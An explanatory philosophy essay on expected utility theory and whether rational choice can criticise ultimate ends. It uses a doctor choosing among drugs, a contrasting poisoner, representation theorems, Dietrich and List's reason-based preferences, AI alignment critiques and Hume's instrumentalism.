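# Rationality as maximising expected utility, and whether the utility function can be taken as given

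## What does it mean to say that a rational action maximises expected utility?

Decision theory is the study of how the beliefs, values and choices of an agent (anyone who can deliberate and act) ought to fit together. According to expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice, an action is rational when no alternative has a higher expected utility for the agent, given the information available. Each possible outcome of an action has a utility, a number that represents how strongly the agent favours it. The action's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities.

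Economists have often used the theory to describe or predict what people do, but its predictions fail in many real situations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out. Those failures don't settle whether people ought to choose this way, which is the question philosophers mostly ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes even the normative theory as a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. The theory takes a person's utilities as given, so someone with cruel or self-destructive values can still maximise expected utility. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a defect in the theory or only a limit on what a theory of rationality should attempt.

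### The definition and its parts

For an option x, with possible outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on, the formula is

EU(x) = P(o₁ if x) × u(o₁) + P(o₂ if x) × u(o₂) + …

P(o₁ if x) is the probability of the first outcome if the agent takes option x, and u(o₁) is the utility of that outcome. The rule is to take the option with the highest total. If several options tie for the highest, any of them will do.

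Options are the things the agent could do, described so that she does exactly one of them. Outcomes are what she cares about for its own sake, and their descriptions must include everything that affects how much she cares. For someone who likes lemonade only in hot weather, "I drink lemonade this weekend" is too coarse an outcome, because its value to her depends on the temperature. It must be split into two outcomes, drinking lemonade this weekend in hot weather and drinking it in cold weather. Decision theorists usually add states, which are features of the world that the agent does not control. The state and her option together determine which outcome she gets.

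### A doctor with three drugs

A doctor is choosing among three drugs for a seriously ill patient. Drug A will certainly give him a partial cure. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Let a complete cure have utility 1, a partial cure 0.9 and death 0. There are two possible states, one where B is the cure and one where C is. She has no reason to favour either, so she gives each a probability of one half.

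| | B cures, C kills (probability 0.5) | C cures, B kills (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give drug A | partial cure: 0.9 | partial cure: 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Give drug B | complete cure: 1 | death: 0 | 0.5 |
| Give drug C | death: 0 | complete cure: 1 | 0.5 |

The sum for drug B is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and the sum for drug C is also 0.5. Drug A has a utility of 0.9 whatever the state, so the doctor should give A.

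She should do so even though she knows for certain that A is not the best drug. In each column another drug would cure him completely, but it is a different drug each time, so neither B nor C beats A in both. "Give him the one that cures" is not an option available to her, because she has to choose a particular drug without knowing which one cures. If a quick and harmless test could distinguish B from C, "test first, then give the cure" would be a fourth option with an expected utility of 1, and giving A straight away would no longer be rational. Without a test, she would need to be more than 90 per cent confident that B is the cure before its expected utility exceeded A's.

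The case adapts one by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Fred Feldman's retelling, with a Dr Jill and her patient John, makes the safe treatment a sure cure with uncomfortable side effects. Jackson used the case in a 1991 paper about morality. He was defending a form of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of actions depends on how good their outcomes are, as Heydari Fard (2018) explains in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*. Jackson argued that a guide to action has to be in some sense present to the agent's mind, and that people must act on "what is available to us at the time". In his theory, the agent's desires ought to match the moral ranking of outcomes. Decision theory has no such requirement, and the 1, 0.9 and 0 in the table represent whatever the doctor in fact values.

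Why should the doctor care about an average when she has only one patient, who will certainly not end up with a utility of 0.5? One traditional answer is that, by the laws of large numbers, someone who takes the same gamble many times will very probably get an average result close to its expected value, so maximising expected utility is a good policy for anyone who faces many choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rational choice lists several objections. Many decisions are made only once or a few times. The argument also requires the gambles to be independent, and they may not be. If the doctor gave drug B to a thousand patients with this illness, they would all recover or all die, since the facts about B do not vary between patients. Her average would be 1 or 0, not close to 0.5. Even when the gambles are independent, a result near the expected value is only highly probable.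 Some theorists reply that no further argument is necessary, because taking suitable means to one's ends under uncertainty simply means weighing outcomes by their probability. Others look for support in the structure of preferences, using the theorem described below.

### Available to whom?

"Given the information available" can mean what the agent believes, what her evidence supports, or what is true. In the table above, the doctor's beliefs and her evidence agree, but a small change to the story would make all three differ.

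Suppose she has skimmed a laboratory report and become 95 per cent sure that B is the cure. The report is about a different illness, as she would have learned by reading it carefully, so B and C are still equally likely on her evidence. Suppose also that the cure is in fact C.

| Probabilities taken from | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| her beliefs | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | B |
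| her evidence | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| the facts | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | C |

The same doctor with the same values now has three different "rational" choices, one of which kills the patient.

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. Williams thinks it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. The natural thing to say is that he has no reason to drink it but thinks he has. Yet Williams allows that if the man does drink, he acts rationally relative to his false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses a similar example, in which someone mistakes a bottle of petrol for water. The drinker has a subjective reason, which depends on the circumstances as he understands them, but lacks an objective reason, which depends on the circumstances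 as they are. A person's evidence can differ from both his beliefs and the facts. In Williams's example, the man's evidence and belief both favour drinking if a barman poured the drink from a bottle labelled gin, but only his belief does if the glass smells strongly of petrol.

The formula does not settle which reading is correct. Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey, who each built a version of the theory, took the probabilities to be the agent's own degrees of belief. So did Jackson, who, according to Heydari Fard, meant the agent's actual beliefs rather than the ones she ought to have. Others use the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. The factual reading is the weakest of the three as an account of rational choice. If every probability is 1 or 0, the word "expected" is redundant, and the doctor has no means of following the resulting instruction (give C).

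Choosing between the belief and evidence readings is harder. On the belief reading, the doctor who misread the report is rational to give B, and she can be faulted only under a separate standard for beliefs. The evidence reading includes that standard in the definition of rational action. Both readings are compatible with any utility function, so choosing between them does not settle whether reason can criticise a person's ends.

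Philosophers also disagree about how to interpret "on the supposition that the agent takes option x". Jeffrey used the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act. Causal decision theorists object that an act can be evidence for a good outcome without helping to bring it about. Their standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor who is right nine times in ten has put a million dollars in a closed box if she foresaw that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing in it if she foresaw that the chooser would also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that it contains the million, so Jeffrey's formula gives that choice the higher expected utility. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because the closed box's contents are already fixed and taking both yields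 a thousand dollars more either way. The two formulas agree when the agent's act has no bearing on which state is actual and each act has a definite outcome in each state. This is true of the doctor, since her reaching for bottle B is no sign that B is the cure.

### Where the numbers come from

The probabilities in the table have a fairly familiar meaning, but the meaning of the utilities is less familiar. What could make it true that a partial cure has a utility of 0.9 for this doctor rather than 0.8?

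The starting point is the doctor's preferences. A preference, in this literature, is a ranking of one option or outcome above another, all things considered. If she can rank any two outcomes, and her ranking has no cycles, then we can assign numbers to any finite list of outcomes so that the one she prefers gets the higher number. These numbers are ordinal, which means they represent only the order of the outcomes, just as Mohs's scale of mineral hardness records only which minerals scratch which. Replacing 1, 0.9 and 0 with 1, 0.4 and 0 would leave the order unchanged.

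It would also reverse the advice. With a partial cure at 0.4, drug A scores 0.4 against 0.5 for each of the others, so the doctor should gamble with her patient's life. Averaging ordinal numbers is therefore worthless for choosing an action, because relabelling the outcomes ought to make no difference but changes the verdict. Expected utility theory needs numbers that also represent how much better the agent considers one outcome than another.

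Ramsey, in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944, proposed to measure those distances with lotteries. In the doctor's case, death is the worst outcome and has utility 0, while a complete cure is the best and has utility 1. Suppose she can choose between a partial cure for certain and a lottery that yields a complete cure with probability p and death otherwise. When p is close to 1 she prefers the lottery, and when it is close to 0 she prefers the certainty. She is indifferent at some value of p in between, and that value is the utility of a partial cure. A utility of 0.9 means that she would accept a risk of up to one in ten of killing the patient for the chance of turning his partial cure into a complete one.

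This makes the original verdict almost obvious, because she considers drug A as good as a 90 per cent chance of a complete cure, and drug B gives her a 50 per cent chance of one.

However, we can infer her utility from her indifference this way only if we assume that she values a lottery at its expected utility, which is the claim in question. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided this assumption by stating four conditions, called axioms, that concern only preferences. They proved that anyone who meets these conditions ranks lotteries as if by expected utility.

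1. **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity.** If she likes the second at least as much as the first, and the third at least as much as the second, then she likes the third at least as much as the first.
3. **Continuity.** If one outcome is worse than a second and the second worse than a third, then some lottery between the worst and the best is exactly as good to her as the one in the middle.
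4. **Independence.** If she likes one prize at least as much as another, then swapping it into a lottery in the other's place, with everything else in the lottery unchanged, never makes the lottery worse in her eyes.

Each of the four can be disputed. On Completeness, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory asks whether a person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think that rationality governs only the judgements a person has and does not require her to have one on every question. A common compromise, due to Jeffrey, requires that she could fill in the missing comparisons without breaking the other rules. The usual defence of Transitivity is that a trader could keep taking money from someone whose preferences are circular.

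Continuity is more plausible than it first looks. Few people would say that they would accept any risk of death for ten dollars, but the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, and crossing a road carries some risk of death. The doctor's 0.9 depends on this axiom. If she held that no chance of a complete cure, however high, could justify any risk of killing a patient whom she could safely help, she would have no point of indifference, and so no number to write in the table. Independence has probably drawn the most criticism, because people with certain attitudes to risk violate it without seeming foolish.

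According to the theorem, a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function (an assignment of numbers to outcomes) such that she ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The lotteries must include ones whose prizes are further lotteries, and the proof assumes that she is indifferent between such a compound lottery and the simple lottery that gives the same final outcomes with the same probabilities. Theorems showing that any preferences that obey certain rules can be described as maximising expected utility are called representation theorems.

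The theorem also shows how far the agent's preferences determine the utility function. If one utility function fits those preferences, so does any other obtained by multiplying it by a positive constant and adding a constant, and no others do. The theorist chooses the zero point and the size of the unit, and the preferences determine the rest. If we assign 0 to a complete cure and −100 to death, a partial cure gets −10. Drug A then has an expected utility of −10 and drugs B and C have −50 each, so drug A still maximises expected utility. A partial cure also still lies nine tenths of the way from the worst outcome to the best. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are related in the same way, since they differ only in their zero point and the size of a degree.

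So the fact that 0.9 is 1.8 times 0.5 does not make drug A "1.8 times as good" as drug B, since that ratio does not hold on the second scale. We also cannot use the numbers to compare how strongly different people feel about an outcome. Two travellers would have identical utility functions if they ranked the same three holidays in the same order and were indifferent between the same lotteries, even if the first loved the top choice and the second merely disliked it less than the others.

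Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are in a fair lottery, but the doctor is not given the probabilities for her drugs. In 1954 Savage proved a theorem for choices like hers, in which the agent's preferences fix both the utilities and the probabilities. Ramsey had sketched a similar result nearly three decades earlier, without a full proof. We can find out what the doctor thinks likely by asking what she would bet on. Suppose we offer her a choice between a small prize if B turns out to be the cure and the same prize if C does. If she does not care which bet she gets, she considers the two equally probable, so she must give each a probability of one half. Savage's result is powerful, but it requires the agent to have preferences over every conceivable pairing of states with outcomes, including some that make no sense, such as an act that brings total bliss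 to everyone even in the state where a meteor has wiped out humanity.

These theorems do not by themselves show that rational people maximise expected utility. That conclusion needs two more premises, which the philosopher Lyle Zynda set out in 2000. The first is that the axioms are requirements of rationality, which is what the disputes above are about. The second is that someone who can be described as having certain degrees of belief and utilities really has them. Several philosophers, including Zynda, have objected to this inference, because the same preferences also fit a description on which the person has incoherent degrees of belief and follows some rule other than maximising expected utility. Something besides the preferences must therefore make the expected-utility description the true one.

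### What a utility is a measure of

That objection leads to an old disagreement about what the numbers stand for. The earliest answers identified utility with a particular good. The classical utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took it to be pleasure or happiness. It can't simply be money, as Daniel Bernoulli had already shown in 1738. Suppose that a ticket offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. It pays 10,000 on average, so someone who weighed only expected money would buy it for 9,000. Bernoulli thought that a rich man would be sensible to buy it at that price and a pauper would not, because each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. The money at stake is the same for both men, so they ought to be weighing something else.

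Most contemporary decision theorists say that utility measures preference, but they disagree about what a preference is. On one view, popular among economists and known as revealed preference theory, a preference is a pattern in what someone chooses or would choose. Utilities then summarise behaviour, so saying that the doctor assigns 0.9 to a partial cure is shorthand for the many choices she would make between cures and lotteries. This view is attractive because choices, unlike states of mind, are observable. Completeness also follows automatically, since a person who has to choose will choose something.

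On the other view, a preference is a mental attitude, a judgement that one thing is more desirable or more worth choosing than another, and it explains choices without being identical to them. Most philosophers and decision theorists hold this view, although revealed preference still has defenders, at least for the purposes of empirical economics. The petrol case supports the majority view. An observer who saw the man drain the glass, and knew nothing of his beliefs, would conclude that he preferred petrol. In fact he wanted gin, and explaining what he did requires both that desire and his mistaken belief about what was in the glass. A defender of revealed preference can reply that a large enough body of choices, including bets about what is in the glass, would separate the desire from the belief, as Savage's theorem does. The reply is fair in principle, but it requires far more choices than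 anyone ever makes, so most of the evidence would have to be hypothetical.

The two views also differ in what they leave open to criticism. If utilities only summarise a person's choices, there is nothing behind the choices to call mistaken or corrupt. If they measure an attitude she really has, it at least makes sense to ask how she came by it and whether it is a good one to have. On this second view, calling an action rational is also a claim about why the person acted, since the doctor can give drug A because of how she values the outcomes. On the first view, her utilities cannot explain her choices, since they are derived from those choices.

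John Broome proposed a third reading in 1991, in which utilities should measure how good outcomes objectively are, and one thing is better than another if and only if a rational person would prefer it. The formula works equally well with these utilities. Using the agent's own preferences, whatever they are, is therefore a philosophical decision, though the usual one, and not a mathematical requirement.

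Whichever reading is right, a person can maximise expected utility without being selfish. The phrase "for the agent" means only that the ranking is hers, whatever it is about, though it can be mistaken for a reference to self-interest. A person can prefer giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners, or prefer dying himself to letting his child die, and the preferred outcome then has the higher utility. Williams makes the same point about the desires that give people reasons to act. He includes personal loyalties, patterns of emotional response and long-term projects among these desires, and adds that an agent will, one hopes, have some that are not egoistic.

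The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1977 that a single ranking is too coarse to describe a person's psychology. He suggested three: one for narrow self-interest, one for self-interest that includes sympathy for others, and one for commitments that may conflict with even this broader self-interest. Any of these motives could lie behind the doctor's numbers. She might want the patient to recover because a death would ruin her practice, because his suffering distresses her, or because she believes she owes him her best efforts even against her own interests. If her utilities are 1, 0.9 and 0 in each case, she makes the same calculation and chooses the same drug.

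## Which parts of a decision does the theory examine, and which does it take as given?

The doctor's choice of drug depends on her probabilities and her utilities. Expected utility theory requires each to be internally consistent, and it also requires her probabilities to change in a prescribed way when she learns something. It has no such rule for her utilities, so it never requires her to value her patient's life more or less because of something she has learned.

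### Rules for revising beliefs

The doctor's probabilities must obey the rules of probability. None can be below 0, a certainty gets 1, and the probability that one or other of two mutually exclusive alternatives is true is the sum of their probabilities. She would break these rules if she gave 0.7 to "B is the cure" and 0.7 to "C is the cure" while knowing that exactly one of them is. The fault can be shown with a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. If she buys a ticket for 70 pence that pays £1 if B is the cure, and a matching ticket on C, she spends £1.40 and gets back £1. Some philosophers doubt that losing money is the right objection to a belief. James Joyce argued in 1998 that the rules can be justified by the accuracy of a person's beliefs as a whole, without appealing to bets.

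Conditionalisation is the rule for changing probabilities. When the doctor becomes certain of something she had given a positive probability, her new probability for any claim should equal her old probability for that claim conditional on what she has learned. Suppose a test identifies the cure correctly four times in five, and it points to B. Before the test, she gave a probability of 0.4 to B being the cure and the test pointing to it (0.5 × 0.8), and 0.1 to C being the cure and the test wrongly pointing to B (0.5 × 0.2). The result rules out the other possibilities, so her new probability for B is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8.

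This rule can bring people with very different opinions close together. Suppose one colleague is 90 per cent sure that B is the cure and another is 90 per cent sure that it isn't. If four independent tests of this kind all point to B, conditionalisation raises the first colleague's confidence in B above 99 per cent and the second's to about 97. But if they disagree about whether a partial cure is worth 0.9 or 0.4, no series of test results requires either of them to change that value.

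The doctor's ranking of the drugs does change with the evidence. If an infallible test pointed to B, she would stop preferring A to B. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, call such preferences derived, because they depend on beliefs about what the options will lead to. They call her preference for a complete cure over death fundamental, because it is between fully specified outcomes. In the standard theory, beliefs have no effect on fundamental preferences, which therefore lie outside rational scrutiny. Dietrich and List contrast this with John Rawls's more familiar picture, in which people can form and revise a conception of the good as well as pursue it.

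The standard theory needs no revision to explain some of the ways experience changes what people want. Someone who tries olives and hates them stops wanting olives because she has learned how they taste to her, and the preference that changed was derived from a standing preference for food she enjoys. The theory has no corresponding account of how she could learn that enjoyment matters less than she thought. When people change their minds about such things, the theory represents this as acquiring a new utility function, and it contains no rule for judging whether the new one improves on the old.

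One way to supply such a rule would be to tie desires to beliefs about value. If the doctor had to want each outcome exactly as much as she believed it to be good, she would revise her utilities in light of evidence about what is good, much as she revises her probabilities in light of evidence about drugs. David Lewis argued in 1988 and 1996 that expected utility theory rules out a necessary connection of this kind, because someone who had it would be dynamically incoherent, with desires and beliefs about goodness that could not stay matched as she learned things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory lists several replies. Some philosophers have formulated the connection in ways that escape Lewis's argument, and others hold that his proof relies on a false assumption. If they are right, the theory permits the connection but doesn't require it.

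The contrast between beliefs and values is easy to overstate. Conditionalisation takes a person from old probabilities to new ones, but the usual subjective version of the theory allows the colleague to start at 0.1, or someone else to start at 0.0001. This is part of what "minimal account of rationality" means in the encyclopedia entry, revised in August 2025. A standard for starting points would have to come from elsewhere, for instance the evidence reading of the probabilities. Still, conditionalisation gives people a way to correct a poor starting belief in light of the facts, provided they did not start at zero, whereas they have no such procedure for correcting a poor utility function.

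### The doctor and the poisoner

Immanuel Kant remarked in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing him have equal value insofar as each serves its purpose perfectly. The doctor's table illustrates his point.

A poisoner in her place could have the same three drugs and the same evidence. He wants the patient dead, so his utilities are the reverse of hers, with 1 for death, 0.1 for a partial cure and 0 for a complete cure.

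| | B cures, C kills (probability 0.5) | C cures, B kills (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give drug A | partial cure: 0.1 | partial cure: 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Give drug B | complete cure: 0 | death: 1 | 0.5 |
| Give drug C | death: 1 | complete cure: 0 | 0.5 |

By the theory's standard, the poisoner should gamble on drug B or C, and it doesn't matter which. Giving drug A would be irrational by that standard, even though it would do the patient some good.

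The four axioms from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derive utilities give no grounds for treating the doctor differently from the man whose preferences are the reverse of hers. If anyone's preferences satisfy the axioms, the reverse preferences do too. If the doctor can rank any two lotteries and her ranking has no cycles, the same is true of the man. Continuity and Independence also still hold when the preferences are reversed.

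### What a free test is worth

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on the decision at hand. Ramsey and Savage had anticipated the result. The idea behind the proof is simple. Suppose that a person can learn some result e before choosing. After each possible result she will take whichever option then looks best, so

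value of looking first = the sum over all results of P(e) × (the highest expected utility of any option, given e).

If she chooses now, she has to take the same option whatever the result would have been, so

value of choosing now = the highest total that any single option achieves when its expected utility given e is weighted by P(e) and summed over all results.

Her expected utility from looking before she chooses can't be lower than from choosing without looking, because after looking she can always do what she would have done anyway. It is higher if some result she thinks possible would make a different option strictly better. The argument assumes that looking does not itself reduce her utility or affect the outcomes, and that she will revise her beliefs by conditionalisation. Some philosophers also take the theorem as partial support for conditionalisation. When looking does reduce her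 utility, she should look first only if the expected gain from the evidence exceeds that loss.

Suppose the doctor and the poisoner can each test the drugs for free, using either the test that is right four times in five or one that is always right.

| | Doctor's choice | Her expected utility | Poisoner's choice | His expected utility | Chance that the poisoner's patient dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
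| No test | drug A | 0.9 | drug B or C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Test right 80 per cent of the time | drug A | 0.9 | the drug it marks as lethal | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Test always right | the cure | 1 | the lethal drug | 1 | 1 |

The weaker test is useless to the doctor, because even a result in favour of B would leave her only 80 per cent sure of it, and she needs to be 90 per cent sure before giving up drug A. The infallible test raises her expected utility from 0.9 to 1. The poisoner benefits from both tests. The infallible one raises his expected utility from 0.5 to 1 and his patient's chance of death from 50 to 100 per cent.

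In every row, the poisoner's expected utility equals his patient's chance of dying, because he assigns 1 to death and 0 to a complete cure and never finds drug A worth giving. Before the tests, only his ignorance about the drugs protected the patient. Good's theorem guarantees that free evidence will not lower his expected utility, so here free evidence about the drugs will not improve the patient's chances.

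Better information can make bad values more harmful in this way, but it doesn't always. The theorem guarantees a gain by the agent's own standards, and the effect on everyone else depends on what the agent wants. Suppose a second poisoner wants the patient dead only as a means of getting his house. If he learns that the patient has left the house to a hospital, he loses his reason to kill. No fact about the will would change the mind of a poisoner who wants the death for its own sake.

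### Reasons behind preferences

Many decision theorists openly leave ends unexamined. In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim quotes the economist Maurice Allais, who held that consistency is the only test of rational ends and that otherwise "Ends are completely arbitrary". Kim also quotes Joyce, who more modestly describes normative decision theory as seeking a standard for the reasoning people use in choosing means to the ends they desire. Joyce is only describing the theory's purpose, whereas Allais is making a claim about ends, which needs a philosophical defence of the kind usually traced to David Hume.

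Kim raises a difficulty for both of them. Taking a person's utilities as given assumes that she has some before the question comes up, but psychologists have evidence that people often construct their preferences on the spot. In one experiment, most students chose a job with a salary of $36,500 and 5 days' holiday over one with $31,500 and 15 days' holiday. In a separate task, the experimenters asked what salary would make a job with 5 days' holiday exactly as good as the $31,500 job. Most gave a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the $31,500 job. Experimenters have reproduced reversals of this kind in many settings, including real betting. Kim concludes that coherence within a single decision isn't enough even for instrumental rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends), because people also need standards for how they construct their preferences. A defender could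 reply that the students were incoherent by the theory's own rules. That seems right, but it leaves open which of the two preferences they should give up.

The encyclopedia entry concedes a related point: expected utility theory lacks the concepts to describe a person's reasons for her preferences. It recommends a model by Dietrich and List as a way to fill the gap. In the version that Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, present, each option has or lacks various properties, and a person attends to only some of them. These are the motivationally salient properties, and the set of them, M, is her motivational state. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. She likes option x at least as much as option y if and only if

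{properties in M that x has} ranks at least as high as {properties in M that y has}.

In their example, a person chooses among four cakes, each either sweet or not and either healthy or not. The person's weighing relation ranks sweet-and-healthy first, then healthy only, then sweet only, then neither.

| Salient properties | Her ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | sweet and healthy; healthy only; sweet only; neither |
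| Sweetness | the two sweet cakes tie for first; the others tie for last |
| Health | the two healthy cakes tie for first; the others tie for last |
| Neither | all four tie |

If someone thinks only about sweetness, she prefers the sweet, unhealthy cake to the healthy one that isn't sweet. If she then gets gallstones and starts to think only about health, her preference reverses. She need not have learned anything new about the cakes, and the weighing relation hasn't changed.

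Dietrich and List prove that a single weighing relation generates all of a person's preferences exactly when those preferences meet two conditions. She must be indifferent between options with the same salient properties, and when new properties become salient, her preference between two options that both lack them must not change. The result assumes that whenever two motivational states are possible, so is the one containing just what they share. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List 2016) presents a later version that adds properties an option has only in some contexts, such as being the last cake on the plate.

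Dietrich and List accept that a traditional theorist can explain some changes of preference without the model, by describing the outcomes more finely. The cake-eater, for example, may always have had fixed preferences over every detailed future, and only learned from her gallstones which futures were likely. But they argue that other changes don't fit this account. It requires her to have given some probability in advance to every relevant outcome, so she can't have been unaware of any of them. It also requires her to be consistent over time, and people whose preferences change are often inconsistent. *A model of non-informational preference change* makes the same case for changes that come from experience or psychological shifts and involve no new information.

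The model helps us criticise ends mainly by distinguishing people whom expected utility theory treats as identical. Before anyone mentions the will, the poisoner who hates the patient and the one who wants the patient's house might assign the same utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0 to the three outcomes. In Dietrich and List's terms, the patient's suffering may be salient to the first man, who counts it in favour of the act, while the second may not be attending to it at all. We could criticise the first for how he weighs the properties and the second for which properties he considers. Dietrich and List's paper on reasons gives the milder case of a reckless driver. The danger of his driving is a normative reason for him to change his preference, meaning that it bears on what he ought to prefer, but it may not be a motivating reason, one that affects what he does prefer.

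The standard for such criticism has to come from outside the model, though Dietrich and List show how the model can express several: a self-interest theory, on which only properties that affect the agent count; a utilitarian theory, on which everyone's welfare counts and is added up; and a Rawlsian theory, based on the position of the worst off. They also note that many economists who officially define rationality as mere consistency go on to assume that people are self-interested, which is already a substantive view about ends. The model takes the weighing relation as given, as the preference ranking was before, so a man whose weighing relation puts cruelty at the top still satisfies both of the model's conditions.

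### Two criticisms of the omission

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) regards expected utility theory's failure to examine ends as a serious fault. The paper is about making AI systems act on human values, which researchers commonly represent as a utility or reward function. Whoever builds such a system has to decide what goes into the function, so a theory that starts from existing preferences leaves out much of the work. Drawing on Max Weber's distinction between instrumental rationality and value rationality, the paper argues that expected utility theory is only a theory of instrumental rationality, because it can derive a person's preferences about means from her preferences about ends but does not explain how to reason about the ends themselves. The neglected questions include how to value animal lives, when a democracy may give up equality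 for efficiency, and whether expected utility theory is itself a desirable standard.

A decision theorist of Joyce's modest kind could agree with nearly all of this and deny that it is an objection, because a theory isn't at fault for leaving out what it doesn't set out to explain. The complaint has more force against the people Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in view, who treat expected utility as a complete theory of rationality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose filling the gap with formal systems that logicians have built for reasoning about duties and preferences and for settling arguments. In an argumentation framework, for example, one lists a set of arguments, records which of them attack which others, and computes the sets that can be accepted together. This would give an agent a way to reason about what to prefer. However, its conclusions depend on the arguments and judgements that people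 put in at the start, so a poisoner who began with vile enough judgements might still reach a defensible set. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the same starting point may support several defensible sets.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, object that rational-choice theories can't explain anything until someone specifies an agent's tastes from outside, and that small changes in the ordering of the utility numbers may alter the results dramatically. They start from society instead. In their theory, an individual resembles a large language model (an AI system trained to continue text) that has absorbed the language and habits of a culture. She acts by completing a pattern, working out what someone like her does in a situation like this. Her preferences emerge from the same process. When she thinks of herself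 as the kind of person who likes rock music, she is drawing an inference from her memories and social surroundings, which doesn't require an existing utility function.

On this view, maximising expected utility is one of several procedures people learn, and communities maintain it through approval and punishment. An economist whose paper violates the axioms has it rejected, and a manager who decides without a cost-benefit analysis may suffer professionally. Elsewhere people do well without the procedure. Leibo and colleagues cite a study of expert Hadza bow makers in Tanzania, who get most of their meat by hunting with their bows. The makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most justified their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way or what the elders had taught them.

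Leibo and colleagues claim that their account explains everything rational-choice theories explain, and more simply, because it uses one mechanism and needs no separately specified utilities. The claim to simplicity is doubtful, since a network that has absorbed an entire culture is a lot to count as one assumption. Their account of where preferences come from is more promising, and expected utility theory does not offer one. But it mainly explains how people behave. People learn from teachers and employers to weigh consequences, but this does not show that weighing them is only a custom, just as learning long division at school does not make its answers a matter of convention. The theory also offers no independent test of ends. Leibo and colleagues accept that some norms do material harm, but they define behaviour as appropriate if a community's conventional pattern of approval and disapproval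 supports it, so a poisoner in a community that honoured poisoning would be acting appropriately.

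## Why leave people's ultimate ends outside rational criticism?

None of the theories so far would count a consistent poisoner as irrational. On the Humean view, no theory could, because ultimate ends, the things a person wants for their own sake, are not open to rational criticism. We can still criticise the poisoner's beliefs about the drugs and his choice of means. On a moderate version of the view, we can also criticise his preferences if they contradict each other. But if he wants the death for its own sake, reasoning cannot show that he is mistaken to want it.

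The view is named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume, and later writers have often stated it as if it were obvious. Bertrand Russell wrote in *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954) that reason means choosing the right means to an end and "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". The economist Herbert Simon, in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), called reason "a gun for hire" that can serve good or bad goals. Trincado (2025) points out in *Bentham and His Offspring* that Aristotle had already remarked that a physician never deliberates about whether to cure his patient, only about how. But that remark describes what a physician does at work, so someone could accept it and still think that people can criticise ends on other occasions.

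### Hume's argument

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", which include desires, aversions and emotions. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, finds two arguments for this claim. The first is that all reasoning is either mathematical or empirical, and neither kind can produce an action by itself. A doctor may know which of two bottles holds poison, but she won't reach for the other one unless she also wants the patient to live.

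The second argument has four steps.

1. A passion is an "original existence", meaning that it does not represent anything.
2. Only something that represents can be true or false, since truth is agreement between a representation and its object.
3. Reason deals only with truth and falsehood.
4. So reason can neither oppose nor endorse a passion.

The doctor's belief that B is the cure is false if the bottle contains poison, because the belief represents the bottle as containing a cure. Her desire that the patient recover does not represent him as recovering, so if he dies, the desire is unsatisfied rather than false.

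Hume accepted that, on his view, it is not contrary to reason "to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of ...". Nor is it contrary to reason for him to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness, or to prefer what he admits is his lesser good to his greater. He claims only that the fault in a man who would let the world end to save his finger is not a fault of reasoning. He was not defending self-interest, since the first example is monstrously selfish but the second is absurdly self-sacrificing, and he was not recommending these preferences. Trincado cites recent work that stresses the "judicious spectator" in Hume's moral theory, and such a spectator could be horrified by the man who would save his finger.

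Reason can still criticise the man's beliefs. He might prefer the world's destruction because he thinks the scratch would give him a fatal infection, or because he thinks the world will end tomorrow anyway. Evidence could then change his preference, although Hume insisted that even in such cases the judgement, and not the passion, is "properly speaking" unreasonable. Now suppose that he has no false beliefs, knows what will happen to everyone, including himself, and still minds the scratch more. Anyone who thinks this preference irrational has to say what mistake he has made, and Hume's argument implies that he has made none.

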